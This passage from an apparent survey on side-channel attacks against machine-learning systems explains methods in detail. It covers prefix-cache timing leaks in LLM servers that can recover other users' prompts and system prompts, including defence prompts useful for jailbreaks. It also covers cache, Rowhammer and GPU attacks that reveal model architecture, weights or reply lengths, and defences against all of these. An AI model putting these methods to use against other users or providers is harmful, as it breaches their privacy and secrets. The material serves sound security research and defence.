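The leak also depends on how finely the server compares prompts. SGLang, a widely used open-source serving program, matches them token by token. Another, vLLM, normally matches blocks of 16 tokens, so a guess gives no signal until all 16 are right. Addagada puts the number of possible blocks at about $10^{83}$ for a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens. That is too many for guessing free text, but an attacker who knows everything in a form except one field can still guess that field. An eight-digit account number has only $10^8$ possible values, and checking whether one is in the cache takes one request. On Addagada's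 server, though, one extra matching block would save less than a millisecond, so the check works best when a long stretch of known text follows the field.

### PromptPeek

*I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes PromptPeek, an attack that uses the order in which replies arrive, so the attacker doesn't have to measure tiny delays. When requests are waiting, SGLang's scheduler can serve those with the longest cached match first. A single extra matching token moves a request up the queue, however little time it saves. The attacker sends filler requests along with the guesses to make a change in order easier to distinguish from chance.

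Wu and colleagues tested PromptPeek on their own server, running a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on one A100 with simulated users. Their attacker had an ordinary user's access but also knew how the server scheduled requests and how the model split text into tokens. For simplicity, they let the attacker generate guesses with the same model as the target. On average, the attacker recovered users' inputs, in full or in part, 99% of the time when it knew the surrounding template. The average success rate was 98% for templates when the attacker knew the input, and 95% with no background knowledge. In one example with a known template, the attacker recovered a person's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests in total.

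The victim's prompt has to stay in memory while the attacker works, but the server discards old entries once other users' requests and the attacker's own guesses fill the memory. In PromptPeek's tests, each simulated user sent 40 requests every three hours, so even 250 users produced about one request per second. A large commercial service could be much busier, and the published results don't show how well PromptPeek would do there.

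### Audits of commercial services

Commercial services have shared caches between customers. *From Models to Services* (2026) reports that Gu and colleagues audited 17 providers in the second half of 2024 and detected prompt caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache across users.

*CacheSolidarity* (Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps a separate cache for each organization and that Anthropic has narrowed its boundary from the organization to the workspace. vLLM still shares its cache among all users by default, but after the timing leak received a public vulnerability number, it added an optional setting that separates them.

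Separating caches by organization protects users only if the provider can tell them apart. OpenRouter is a gateway that forwards its customers' requests to many model providers, by default under its own accounts. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether this default made OpenRouter's customers share a cache. One account, acting as the victim, sent a prompt of 4,096 random letters, each about one token. Another account then sent a prompt with the same first 3,891 tokens. Fahey collected 250 pairs of measurements for each arrangement in November and December 2025, using one model per provider.

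| Provider | Two accounts, direct access | Two accounts through OpenRouter, default | Two accounts through OpenRouter, own provider keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groq | No sharing found | Cached tokens reported for 100% of probes | No sharing found |
| Fireworks | No sharing found | Mean time to first token fell from 428 to 386 ms | No sharing found |
| OpenAI | No sharing found | Cached tokens reported for 4.8% of probes | No sharing found |

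Only the Fireworks result is a timing leak. At Groq and OpenAI, the evidence came from the cached-token count that the providers deliberately include in their replies. A threat model should therefore list that count among the outputs. OpenAI's 4.8% is about 12 of 250 probes, far below the 50% detection threshold Fahey had set. Those matches still indicate some sharing, because thousands of random letters would not match by chance.

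Timing alone would not have revealed the cache sharing at Groq. It was also misleading in a control test there, where one account repeated its own prompts directly and cache hits took longer than misses (766 milliseconds against 460). Fahey used only simulated victims and recovered nobody's prompt, so the audit shows that the caches were shared but does not measure how much text an attacker could have extracted. OpenRouter acknowledged the report in 2025, but Fahey describes no fix.

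### Model size, prompt length, load and hardware

Whether an attacker can tell cache hits from misses by their timing depends on the server. Pennas and colleagues recorded the time to the first token for hits and misses under different conditions and measured how much the two sets of times overlapped. If they overlapped completely, the timing would give an attacker no information.

Cache hits were easier to recognize with longer shared prefixes and larger models, because a match then saves more computation. The timing difference between hits and misses was negligible for a model with 0.5 billion parameters. It was clear for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters once the prefix was long enough, and a shorter prefix was enough for larger models.

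Heavy load and faster hardware both made cache hits harder to distinguish from misses. On a 13-billion-parameter model with prefixes of up to 500 tokens, the gap in response time shrank as requests arrived faster, until waiting in the queue took up most of the time and hits looked as slow as misses. A 7-billion-parameter model handled misses much faster on an H100 GPU than on the older A100, so a hit saved less time.

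In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran an attack that uses the time to the first token to find one hidden token among 467 candidates. Without a defence, it found 92.4% of the targets on a 14-billion-parameter model, 33.4% on an 8-billion-parameter model and 6.2% on a 1.8-billion-parameter model. An attack based on the order of replies found 68.8%, 81.8% and 67.6% on the same three models. A small model therefore offers little protection if the server serves the longest match first. Heavy load may not help against the reply-order attack either, since it relies on requests waiting in a queue.

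### What the leak changes in a threat model

A prefix cache reveals text that other people have sent, and for most users the main harm is the loss of privacy. Pennas and colleagues ran an automatic detector over three collections of chatbot conversations and found personal information in 19% to 27% of prompts.

The leak can reveal something about a model's architecture, but not its weights or gradients. Gu and colleagues used the leak to infer that one of OpenAI's embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, has a decoder-only architecture. In that design, later tokens don't affect the results for earlier ones, so the server can reuse those results when another input begins with the same text.

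For robustness, the most important text is the system prompt, including any defence instructions in it. If the threat model treats this text as secret, a shared cache may make that assumption false. Someone who has downloaded the chatbot's weights could add the recovered system prompt to a private copy and compute gradients for the input that the live system receives. The optimized prompt that RPO adds to block harmful requests would be exposed in the same way. It is uncertain how much this would help a jailbreak, because Wu and colleagues measured how much text they recovered and how many requests it took, but not whether the text made later attacks more successful.

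To recover a system prompt, the attacker must also control the prompt from its first token. Customers who use a chatbot only through its own website can't do this, because the company puts the same system prompt before every message. They can probe only what other customers typed after it. In Wu and colleagues' test of template recovery, the attacker could use both the application and the model server behind it. An application built on a gateway such as OpenRouter may give an attacker the same access, since the attacker can send prompts directly to the same provider through that gateway.

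If the threat model already gives the attacker the system prompt and the defence, as Kerckhoffs's principle recommends, the leak adds nothing to the robustness test. It is also irrelevant to the image classifier, which has no prompts to cache. But it matters to an evaluator who sends secret test questions to a shared service, because another customer who suspects that a question is in the test could check by timing the server's response to it.

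### Separate caches

The simplest defence is to give each user a separate cache. The server can do this by mixing a secret value for each user, called a salt, into the labels it uses to look up cached text. Another user's guess then never matches, which removes the differences in timing, reply order and cached-token counts. The protection depends on identifying users correctly, which OpenRouter's default arrangement didn't do.

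Separate caches prevent users from sharing cached work, which slows responses. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that they lengthened the time to the first token by 2.3% to 8.9% on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3% to 38.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one. Yan and Zhang measured increases of 44% to 46% on their 14-billion-parameter model, and of several times on their smallest model under heavier load. The slowdown depends on how much text users have in common, so a provider would need to measure it on its own traffic.

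Addagada proposes applying the salt only where the private part of a prompt begins. Users could then still share a long public introduction. From the earlier measurements, Addagada estimates that the server would keep about 93% of the benefit of caching for a 2,000-token introduction and a 119-token private ending, but did not test this. The provider would also have to decide where each prompt becomes private.

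### Selective sharing

Selective sharing restricts only the text that seems risky. SafeKV, the system proposed in *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, looks for private content and keeps it out of the shared cache. *CachePrune* (2026) has the same aim but tries to separate sensitive entries from harmless ones within a prompt, so that users can share more of it. Both depend on recognizing what is private, even in a sentence such as "I pick up insulin weekly", which reveals a medical condition without containing a name or number.

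CacheSolidarity, the system built by Pennas and colleagues, monitors how users share cached text, not what the text says. When a second user reuses the beginning of somebody's prompt, the system marks the point where the match ended. After that, only the prompt's owner can reuse the cached text beyond that point. An attacker who guesses wrong therefore cannot test another guess, even from another account, but a correct first guess still produces a cache hit. Secrets in the first cached block have no protection.

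In tests on four sets of prompts, CacheSolidarity protected 96.1% of prompts and SafeKV protected 97.0%. Pennas and colleagues simulated the attacker's guesses with BERT, a fairly small language model, and a stronger model would probably get more of them right on the first try. They wrote their own version of SafeKV because its code was not public. In most tests, SafeKV's content checker ran on the same GPU as the main model, which slowed SafeKV down. When the checker had a separate GPU, SafeKV's speed came much closer to CacheSolidarity's.

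CacheSolidarity can also switch its protection off when cache hits and misses take similar times, for example under heavy load. This saves work if response time is the only signal an attacker can use. But if the server handles requests with the longest cached match first, the order of replies also leaks information once a queue forms, and CacheSolidarity could switch its protection off at that point.

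### Mirage

Mirage keeps the shared cache but hides the hits. It counts how many different continuations each account tries after a sensitive prefix. By default, the first gets no added delay. If the account quickly tries a second, Mirage delays the replies to that account so that hits look like slow misses. It delays every token in a reply by the same amount, because delaying only the first would make the next few arrive in a burst. It also shuffles replies to simultaneous guesses to hide the order that PromptPeek relies on.

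Yan and Zhang tested the Mirage defence against three attacks on three models. The success rate of the order-based attack fell to 0%, and those of the two timing attacks fell to at most 0.4%. On the 8-billion-parameter model, an ordinary first request for sensitive text took 150 milliseconds, about the same as without Mirage, while requests during an attack took 418 milliseconds. Public prompts slowed by no more than 1.5%.

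Mirage left a small timing signal. Yan and Zhang trained classifiers to tell cache hits from misses using the timing of the whole reply, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The classifiers scored 0.81 to 0.99 without Mirage and 0.53 to 0.63 with it. Yan and Zhang argue that an attacker would need too many guesses to exploit the remaining signal.

The argument is less convincing for an attacker with many accounts. Mirage pools anonymous users but keeps a separate count for each registered account, so 400 accounts would get 400 undelayed guesses, enough to cover most of the 467 candidates in Yan and Zhang's own test. Mirage also needs the provider to label sensitive prefixes or treat everything on a private service as sensitive. It leaves the cache shared, so a service that reports cached-token counts would still reveal the hits.

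The protection figures below come from different tests, so they don't rank the defences.

| Defence | Measured protection | Main assumption | Measured slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | At most 1% of targets recovered | The provider can tell users apart | 2% to 46% in most tests, several times on a small model under load |
| SafeKV | 97.0% of prompts protected | The checker recognizes private text | Little on public prompts, more if the checker shares a GPU |
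| CacheSolidarity | 96.1% of prompts protected | The attacker's first guess is wrong | Usually within 10% of an unrestricted cache |
| Mirage | At most 0.4% of targets recovered | Few accounts per attacker, and no cached-token counts | At most 1.5% on public prompts, about 270 ms per reply during an attack |

Some services also use a semantic cache, which stores finished replies and returns one when a new question is similar enough to an old one. A hit skips generating a reply, which took 70 to 450 milliseconds in Yan and Zhang's tests. Without a defence, Yan and Zhang could tell which of ten medical topics somebody had asked about in 96% to 99% of trials. A version of Mirage adapted to this cache reduced the rate to between 4% and 13%, compared with 10% for guessing.

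### Speculative decoding

Separating the caches doesn't remove every timing leak. In speculative decoding, a small, fast model drafts several tokens ahead and the main model checks them in a single step. The reply comes sooner when the main model accepts more of the draft, so predictable text arrives faster than unusual text.

*Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that an attacker can use these differences to infer how predictable a hidden conversation is, and from that infer its topic or some of its details. The signal comes from the text being generated, so it doesn't require two users to have sent the same prefix. Mirage would not hide this signal because it deliberately preserves the gaps between tokens.

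## Leaks through shared processors and memory

Anyone who can send requests to a language-model server can time its replies. An attacker who rents part of the same physical machine, called a co-located tenant, can run a program there that measures much more, often without querying the target. The operating system stops tenants from reading each other's data, but they share a processor, memory and sometimes a GPU.

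### How one program reveals another's activity

Programs that share hardware compete for it, which security researchers call contention. For instance, if the target uses memory heavily, the attacker's reads take longer. The attacker can therefore learn about the target by timing their own operations.

The best-studied example is the processor's cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used code and data. It is a piece of hardware, unlike the prefix caches in language-model servers, and every program on the processor uses it automatically. Attackers have two standard ways to observe it:

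- Flush+Reload works when the attacker and the target run the same copy of some code, such as a software library that the operating system loads only once. The attacker removes a piece of that code from the cache, waits, and times how long it takes to read it again. A fast read means that the target ran the code in the meantime.
- Prime+Probe needs no common code. The attacker fills part of the cache with their own data, waits, and reads it back. A slow read means that another program pushed some of the data out.

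Both methods reveal which code ran and when. A neural network runs through its layers in a fixed order, so an attacker can learn a lot about its architecture from this record. The record reveals almost nothing about the weights, because multiplication uses the same instructions whatever the numbers are.

### Working out the architecture from the cache

*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018) describes an attack on image classifiers running on an ordinary processor (CPU). The attacker runs a program on the same chip and knows which machine-learning framework and mathematical library the target uses. The attack relies on matrix multiplication making up most of the work in each layer.

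A convolutional layer slides small square filters across an image. To do this quickly, the library flattens each filter into a row of one matrix and each patch of the image into a column of another. If the layer has $D_{i+1}$ filters of width $R$ and its input has $D_i$ channels (three for a colour photograph), the sizes are

$$(D_{i+1}\times D_iR^2)\cdot(D_iR^2\times \text{number of patches})$$

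Anyone who learns the sizes of the two matrices can work out the number of filters and their width. The attacker does so in five steps.

1. **Count the multiplications.** Each convolutional layer needs one multiplication per image. Consecutive multiplications of the same size belong to the same layer, so the attacker can count the layers.
2. **Count the blocks.** Libraries cut large matrices into blocks that fit in the cache. The attacker watches for the functions that copy and multiply blocks and counts how often each one runs. The block size is public for an open-source library, and Yan and colleagues worked it out by experiment for a closed one.
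3. **Measure the remainder.** A matrix rarely divides evenly into blocks. The open-source library OpenBLAS makes the last two blocks smaller and equal in size, and a smaller block takes proportionally less time.
4. **Convert sizes into layers.** The attacker reverses the formula above to get the number and width of the filters.
5. **Find the connections.** Some networks add the output of one layer to that of a much later one. The addition takes time, so an unusually long pause between multiplications marks the place where such a shortcut ends.

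For the third step, suppose that the block size is $P$, that the attacker counts $N$ blocks, and that full and small blocks take times $t_{\text{full}}$ and $t_{\text{small}}$. The length of that side of the matrix is

$$m=(N-2)P+2\,\frac{t_{\text{small}}}{t_{\text{full}}}\,P$$

If the block size is 100 and a side has five blocks, the last two of which each take 75% as long as the others, the side's length is 3 × 100 + 2 × 75 = 450. The method gives only a range when a side is shorter than two full blocks, because there is no full block to compare with.

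Because the filter width must be a whole number, an attacker can often narrow the range to one value. Suppose the previous layer has 64 filters and the attacker knows only that the next layer's input matrix has between 500 and 700 rows. Dividing the number of rows by 64 gives the square of the filter width, which must lie between 7.8 and 10.9. The only perfect square in that range is 9, so the filters are three pixels wide and the matrix has 576 rows.

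Yan and colleagues tested the attack on two well-known networks and two libraries. They counted how many architectures remained possible:

| Network | Without the attack | With OpenBLAS | With Intel's MKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | More than $10^{35}$ | 16 | 64 |
| ResNet-50 | More than $10^{46}$ | 512 | 6,144 |

The attacker can train all 16 candidates for VGG-16 and see which one behaves most like the target. Training 6,144 candidates would take far longer, since each one needs hours or days. These counts assume conventional designs, with filters in multiples of 64 and widths of 1 to 11, so the candidates might not include a network with unusual dimensions. Yan and colleagues ran the attacker and the target under the same operating system on one four-core workstation. They cite earlier work on getting a program onto the same cloud machine as a chosen target, but did not repeat that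 step.

### Recognizing a network from its layers

DeepRecon, described in *Security Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Hong, Davinroy and colleagues, 2018), uses Flush+Reload to monitor a different part of the software, the TensorFlow framework, which runs a particular function for each kind of layer. The attacker counts the calls to these functions and notes their order to identify convolutional layers, pooling layers (which shrink the image) and activation functions (the non-linear steps between layers), some of which matrix multiplication alone does not reveal.

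Cache Telepathy, Yan and colleagues' attack, works only if the CPU does the multiplications. The attacker can use Prime+Probe, which doesn't require sharing code with the target. DeepRecon requires the attacker and the target to use the same copy of the framework, but Hong and colleagues argue that it would work even if a GPU did the multiplications, because the CPU still runs the framework functions that start them. DeepRecon doesn't normally reveal the size of each layer, which is the main thing Cache Telepathy recovers.

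An attacker using DeepRecon needs to observe the network classify only one input. The results table gives an average total error of 1.1 across 62 counted items for the VGG19 network, and 2.3 across 173 for ResNet50. The accompanying text gives 2.6 and 3.1 and does not explain the difference. Both networks consist of standard groups of layers, so the attacker can often correct a missed layer by recognizing the group.

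Hong and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to recognize 13 published networks from these counts, using 50 observations of each. The best classifier was right every time, and the average accuracy over repeated tests was 90%. The target had to be one of the 13, which makes the task much easier than reconstructing an unknown design.

Recognizing a network can still help an attacker, because developers often take a published network, keep most of its weights and retrain only the last few layers. The attacker can download the same weights and start with a surrogate that already matches most of the target. Hong and colleagues give the example of a malware scanner on a victim's computer. Sending it many test files might raise an alarm, but a malicious browser extension could watch the cache while the scanner did its normal work. The attacker would then prepare the malware offline against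 a surrogate. Hong and colleagues measured how well an attacker could recognize the network from the cache, but not how much the surrogate improved the malware.

They also checked whether DeepRecon could recover the target's inputs or weights, and found that the framework multiplies matrices the same way whatever numbers they contain. They suspected that this was a general limit of attacks that watch which instructions run, and that stealing weights would require reading the target's memory.

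### Reading weight bits through memory faults

*DeepSteal* (Rakin, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2021) describes an indirect way to do that, using a defect in memory chips known as Rowhammer. A memory chip stores each bit as a small electric charge in a cell, and the cells are arranged in rows. If a program repeatedly accesses one row very rapidly, it can drain charge from cells in the next row and flip a bit there from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0.

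Rowhammer is best known as a way to corrupt data. It can also reveal data, because whether a vulnerable cell flips depends on the bits directly above and below it. A cell that holds 0 usually flips if both of those neighbours hold 1, and usually doesn't otherwise. The attacker therefore arranges three rows:

| Row | Who controls it | Bit if the secret is 1 | Bit if the secret is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
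| Above | The target | 1 | 0 |
| Middle | The attacker | 0, which flips to 1 | 0, which stays 0 |
| Below | The attacker | 1 | 1 |

The attacker rapidly accesses the outer rows of memory, then reads the bit between them, which they own. They learn the target's bit without reading or changing it, so the target keeps working normally, with no crash to investigate. An earlier attack of this kind needed two copies of the secret, one on each side of the attacker's bit. Rakin and colleagues replaced one copy with the attacker's own data, because a machine-learning framework keeps only one copy of the weights.

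Only a few memory cells are vulnerable, so the attacker works in rounds and gets the operating system to move the target's weights next to different cells each time. Rakin and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11 million weights of 8 bits each. After about 4,000 rounds, they had recovered the leading bit of more than 90% of the weights and every bit of 55% to 63%. The rounds took 17.3 days when the attacker targeted all bits and 10.4 days when the attacker concentrated on leading bits. The owner would have to leave the model unchanged for that long, because bits recovered before and after retraining would belong to different sets of weights.

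### Training a surrogate on partial weights

An attacker with 90% of the leading bits still lacks a working model but can use the bits to guide the training of a surrogate. For example, if the target stores each weight as a whole number from −128 to 127, the leading bit gives the sign, so a leading 0 means the weight lies between 0 and 127. If the second bit is 1, the weight lies between 64 and 127. Each further bit halves the range, and all eight give the exact value. A lower bit is much less useful without the leading one, because the possible values are still scattered over the whole range. Rakin and colleagues discard such bits.

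They give the surrogate the same architecture as the target and treat its weights in three ways. Weights with all eight bits known keep their exact values. Weights with some leading bits known start in the middle of their possible range, and training may not move them outside it. Weights with no usable bits start at random and train normally. For the partly known weights, the surrogate's training minimizes

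$$L(W)+\lambda\,\lVert W-W_{\text{mean}}\rVert$$

where $L$ is the usual error on labelled images, $W_{\text{mean}}$ holds the midpoints of the ranges, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly to pull each weight towards its midpoint. The last few rounds of training drop both the pull and the limits, so that the weights can settle.

The attacker then runs PGD on the surrogate and uses the resulting images in an ordinary transfer attack, with the usual perturbation budget of about 8.

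Rakin and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the architecture, perhaps from a cache attack, and has up to 10% of the labelled training data. In the tests, the attacker had about 8%, or 4,096 photographs for the main dataset. The attacker never sees the target's outputs while building the surrogate, so limiting queries or monitoring for suspicious ones would not stop this stage. The paper calls this setting "semi-black box", which conveys few of these details.

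### How much the leaked bits help

The main control was a surrogate trained on the same data with the target's architecture but no leaked bits. The table gives the target's accuracy on small photographs in ten categories, so a lower number means a stronger attack. "Leading bits" means the attacker used only the leading bit of each weight, and "all usable bits" adds the bits that follow it.

| What the attacker used | ResNet-18 | ResNet-34 | VGG-11 |
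|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 93.2% | 93.1% | 90.0% |
| Architecture only | 62.6% | 63.5% | 62.1% |
| Leading bits, 1,500 rounds | 54.8% | 55.1% | 58.3% |
| Leading bits, 3,000 rounds | 12.5% | 7.6% | 37.6% |
| Leading bits, 4,000 rounds | 2.2% | 2.1% | 26.4% |
| All usable bits, 4,000 rounds | 1.9% | 1.7% | 17.2% |
| Complete weights | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.6% |

On the two ResNets, the transfer attack was almost as strong as a white-box attack. The leading bits recovered in 4,000 rounds produced nearly the whole effect, though they made up only about 11.5% of all the bits in ResNet-18. The sign of each weight is evidently much more useful to an attacker than its exact size. On VGG-11, the attack was clearly weaker than one with complete weights.

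These results illustrate what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. An evaluator who gave the attacker only ResNet-18's architecture would have measured 62.6% accuracy under attack, but white-box PGD fooled the classifier on every image, so its true robust accuracy was zero. The 62.6% depended entirely on keeping the weights secret, and leaking some of their bits removed nearly all of it.

The architecture-only row also gives a rough idea of how useful the information recovered by cache attacks is to an attacker. Rakin and colleagues use it to represent *Cache Telepathy* and similar methods, generously assuming that they find the exact architecture. But the architecture-only attack probably isn't the strongest one available without leaked weights. The paper also cites an earlier black-box attack that lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 20.5%. Compared with that attack, the leaked bits lowered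 accuracy by about 19 more percentage points instead of 61, although the two attacks may have had different data and access.

Tests on two other datasets show that copying a model's answers and finding its weaknesses are separate achievements. Agreement here is the share of unaltered test images that the surrogate and the target label the same way.

| Dataset and target | Agreement, architecture only | Agreement, leaked bits | Accuracy under attack, architecture only | Accuracy under attack, leaked bits | Accuracy under attack, complete weights |
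|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten categories, ResNet-18 | 73.6% | 90.6% | 62.6% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| A hundred categories, ResNeXt-50 | 34.0% | 64.1% | 42.7% | 6.6% | 0.0% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 68.3% | 43.5% | 4.3% |

An evaluator can't judge how dangerous a stolen copy is by how well it imitates the original on ordinary inputs. The traffic-sign surrogate agreed with its target almost perfectly but produced a fairly weak attack. The hundred-category surrogate disagreed with its target on more than a third of the images, yet its attack was nearly as strong as a white-box one. Rakin and colleagues suggest that the larger traffic-sign images made transfer harder.

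The surrogates' accuracy follows the same pattern as agreement. Compared with knowing the architecture alone, having the leaked bits raised accuracy from 72.7% to 89.2% for ResNet-18, from 32.8% to 59.8% for the hundred categories, and from 98.7% to 99.6% for the traffic signs. The traffic-sign surrogate was slightly more accurate than the target, so a thief who only wanted a working classifier would have gained very little from the leaked bits.

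More bits didn't always help the attacker. After 1,500 rounds, using all the usable bits on VGG-11 left its accuracy at 63.5%, slightly higher than with the architecture alone. Rakin and colleagues think the pull towards the midpoints was too strong when the attacker knew so few bits. They also seem to have applied the recovery rates measured on ResNet-18 to all three networks, although VGG-11 has 132 million weights, 12 times as many as ResNet-18, so a real attack on VGG-11 would presumably take longer than the table shows.

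### Whether the hardware assumptions still hold

Rakin and colleagues tested one desktop computer with two modules of DDR3 memory, which was already an old type. On these modules, 71% of memory pages contained at least one vulnerable cell. The paper describes Rowhammer as common in both DDR3 and its successor, DDR4, but reports no weight-stealing results on DDR4 or newer memory, so it is unclear whether the attack would work on a current server.

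The underlying defect still exists. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) cites recent work that flipped bits in GPU memory, in one case on GPUs with error-correcting memory. However, it describes these attacks as corrupting data or taking control of the machine. Using the flips to read someone's model weights would be a further step.

*DeepSteal* also assumes that the model runs on the CPU, with its weights unencrypted in main memory, and that the attacker's program runs on the same processor core. The method as tested doesn't reach weights in a GPU's own memory. It also fails if the processor encrypts the weights before they enter main memory, as a trusted execution environment does. The paper is evidence that a partial leak of weights may be nearly as bad as a complete one, but it is much weaker evidence about how likely such a leak is today.

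### Leaks inside one GPU

Large language models usually run on GPUs, where sharing creates different leaks, the simplest of which requires no timing measurements. Each program on a GPU uses a small scratch memory for intermediate results. If the GPU doesn't clear this memory when it switches programs, the next program can read what the last one left there. In January 2024, the security company Trail of Bits disclosed such a flaw, called LeftoverLocals, in some GPUs from Apple, AMD, Qualcomm and Imagination. Its demonstration program took turns with a chatbot on the same GPU and recovered enough leftover data to reconstruct the chatbot's reply. Clearing the memory between programs removes the leak.

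Contention is harder to remove. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) feature divides one GPU into partitions, each with its own share of the processing units and memory, so tenants shouldn't affect one another. Nazaraliyev and colleagues found that the partitions still shared two things on the GH200, an NVIDIA product that combines a CPU and a GPU.

One leak comes from counters shared by all the partitions of a GPU. The GPU can read data in the CPU's main memory, but reading from its own memory is faster. The hardware counts how often the GPU reads each region of main memory, and after 256 reads the driver, the software that manages the GPU, moves the data into the GPU's memory. The whole GPU has only 256 of these counters. If another tenant is reading many regions, the hardware takes a counter away from the attacker's region and the count starts again. The attacker sees that their data did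 not move after 256 reads and concludes that someone else was active.

The driver is the other shared part. It handles data-transfer requests in sequence, so when it is busy with one tenant, another tenant's data moves later than usual. The attacker can detect the delay by counting the reads they complete before the data arrives. The count is normally 20 to 30.

Two cooperating programs can use either the counters or the driver as a covert channel between partitions. The counters carried 8,500 bits per second with an error rate of 1.5%. The driver carried 8,100 bits per second with an error rate of 4%, but it worked in only about half of the runs.

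An attacker learns less detail when the other tenant isn't cooperating. Nazaraliyev and colleagues recorded the driver's delays while the target ran known programs, then trained classifiers to recognize the patterns. They identified 25 GPU programs with almost 94% accuracy, 25 CPU benchmark programs with 89%, and 20 language models with 94%. The CPU result means a tenant who never uses the GPU can still leak information. A language-model classifier trained on one provider's machine was right 72% of the time on another's, compared with 5% expected by chance.

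They also estimated how much text a small language model had processed, counting the prompt and reply together, with an average error of 4.6 tokens. The attacker already knew which model was running, and the model handled one prompt at a time. The held-out recordings seem to come from the same 20 prompts as the training recordings, so the error on new prompts could be larger.

The signals for language models came largely from the beginning and end of a run. The attacker recognized a model from the burst of activity as it loaded, and estimated the length of the text from when the program began to shut down. A commercial server that loads its model once and then answers requests for weeks might rarely produce either signal.

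Nazaraliyev and colleagues reported the leaks to NVIDIA, which acknowledged the findings but did not consider them a security issue. NVIDIA replied that the leakage was coarse-grained and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the connection that carries data between the CPU and the GPU. The researchers answered that their attacks don't require tenants to share that connection. NVIDIA's first point fairly describes the results, since none of the attacks recovered weights, prompts or replies. The second may mean that untrusted tenants shouldn't share a GH200 at all. If so, the risk depends on what cloud providers do, and Nazaraliyev and colleagues expect them to share such expensive machines among tenants.

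Of the information this attack reveals, the language model's identity matters most for robustness. If the model's weights are public, the attacker is in the same position as with the downloadable chatbot behind a secret filter, even though the service looks like a black box.

### Leaks between separate GPUs

Song, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, found that giving each tenant a whole GPU doesn't always isolate tenants from each other. Two GPUs in the same server may still exchange data with main memory through the same memory controller, the hardware that handles reads and writes. The attacker uses one GPU to read their own data in main memory repeatedly and times the reads, which can take longer when the target's GPU writes to main memory.

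The strength of the signal depends mainly on how widely the target's writes are spread across memory. At a steady 4 gigabytes per second, writes to a small region hardly affected the attacker's reads, while writes to a large region slowed them by a median of 80 nanoseconds, enough to distinguish the two cases perfectly. Song and colleagues trace this to address translation. Before a GPU can use a page of main memory, the hardware must look up where the page is. The hardware caches recent lookups, but when the target uses many pages, it has to fetch more of the address tables from main memory, and these fetches compete with the attacker's reads.

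Two controls support this explanation. The signal vanished when Song and colleagues turned address translation off and returned when they turned it back on. The target's effect on the attacker's reads also fell from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond when the target used a different memory controller.

A chatbot that keeps part of its data in main memory writes to it continuously while generating a reply, so the attacker can tell how long generation takes. Song and colleagues used this timing to rank replies by length almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.99 on test data. They also inferred whether the chatbot had refused a request, with up to 95.5% balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on refusals and on other replies). Detecting refusals this way works only for models whose refusals are much shorter than their answers. The complete attack also failed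 on about a third of newly started targets, because the attacker couldn't tell where one request ended and the next began. The rank correlation presumably doesn't reflect those failures.

Song and colleagues tested production software, using vLLM with LMCache, an add-on that stores cached keys and values outside the GPU. The server sent data to main memory in short bursts, and the signal was too weak to use. They conclude that the leak requires sustained writing. Testing one server configuration doesn't show that every commercial service is safe, but it does mean that the high accuracies apply to models run with some of the work or data kept in main memory.

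Learning the length of a response to another customer, or whether the model refused, reveals something about that customer's conversation but doesn't help an attacker find an input that makes the model fail. Attackers can tell whether their own jailbreaks worked by reading the replies. Evaluators have more reason to worry, because another customer on the same hardware might learn which of their secret test prompts the model refused.

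### What each attack recovered

*Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi, 2025), a survey of hardware side channels, divides the attacker's possible targets into architecture, parameters (mainly the weights) and inputs. These are easy to confuse. The survey itself credits *Cache Telepathy* with recovering parameters, although Yan and colleagues recovered only the architecture. The difference matters in practice because the leaked weight bits made the attack on ResNet-18 far stronger than the architecture alone did. The GPU attacks recover other kinds of information, namely workload identity and text length.

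| Attack | What it recovered | What it did not recover | Use to someone attacking the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache Telepathy | Architecture, narrowed to between 16 and 6,144 candidates | Weights, inputs | A surrogate with the right structure, which still needs training |
| DeepRecon | Kinds, number and order of layers, and identity among 13 known networks | Weights, inputs | The same, or a ready-made surrogate if the target reuses public weights |
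| DeepSteal | Leading bits of over 90% of the weights, and all bits of 55% to 63% | The remaining bits | Transfer attacks close to white-box strength on some undefended image classifiers |
| LeftoverLocals | Text of a chatbot's reply | Not applicable to GPUs that clear their memory | Little, since the main harm is to privacy |
| PAGE404 | Workload identity, including which of 20 language models, and approximate text length | Weights, text of prompts or replies | A copy to practise on, if the model's weights are public |
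| Cross-GPU channel | Reply length and, for some models, refusals | Weights, architecture, text of prompts or replies | Little, unless the attacker is watching somebody else's evaluation |

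## Leaks through power draw and electromagnetic emissions

The energy a device uses to multiply numbers depends on what those numbers are. Someone close enough to measure the device's power draw, or the magnetic field around it, can therefore test guesses about a model's individual weights. Cache attacks, by contrast, reveal which instructions ran but almost nothing about the weights.

### Why the energy depends on the numbers

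A chip stores numbers as bits, and its transistors use energy when they switch. Suppose a register, a small store inside the processor, holds 0000. Writing 1111 changes four bits, while writing 0001 changes only one and takes slightly less energy. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) traces both power and electromagnetic leaks to this switching. Switching changes the current, which produces a changing magnetic field that a probe near the chip can pick up without touching the circuit.

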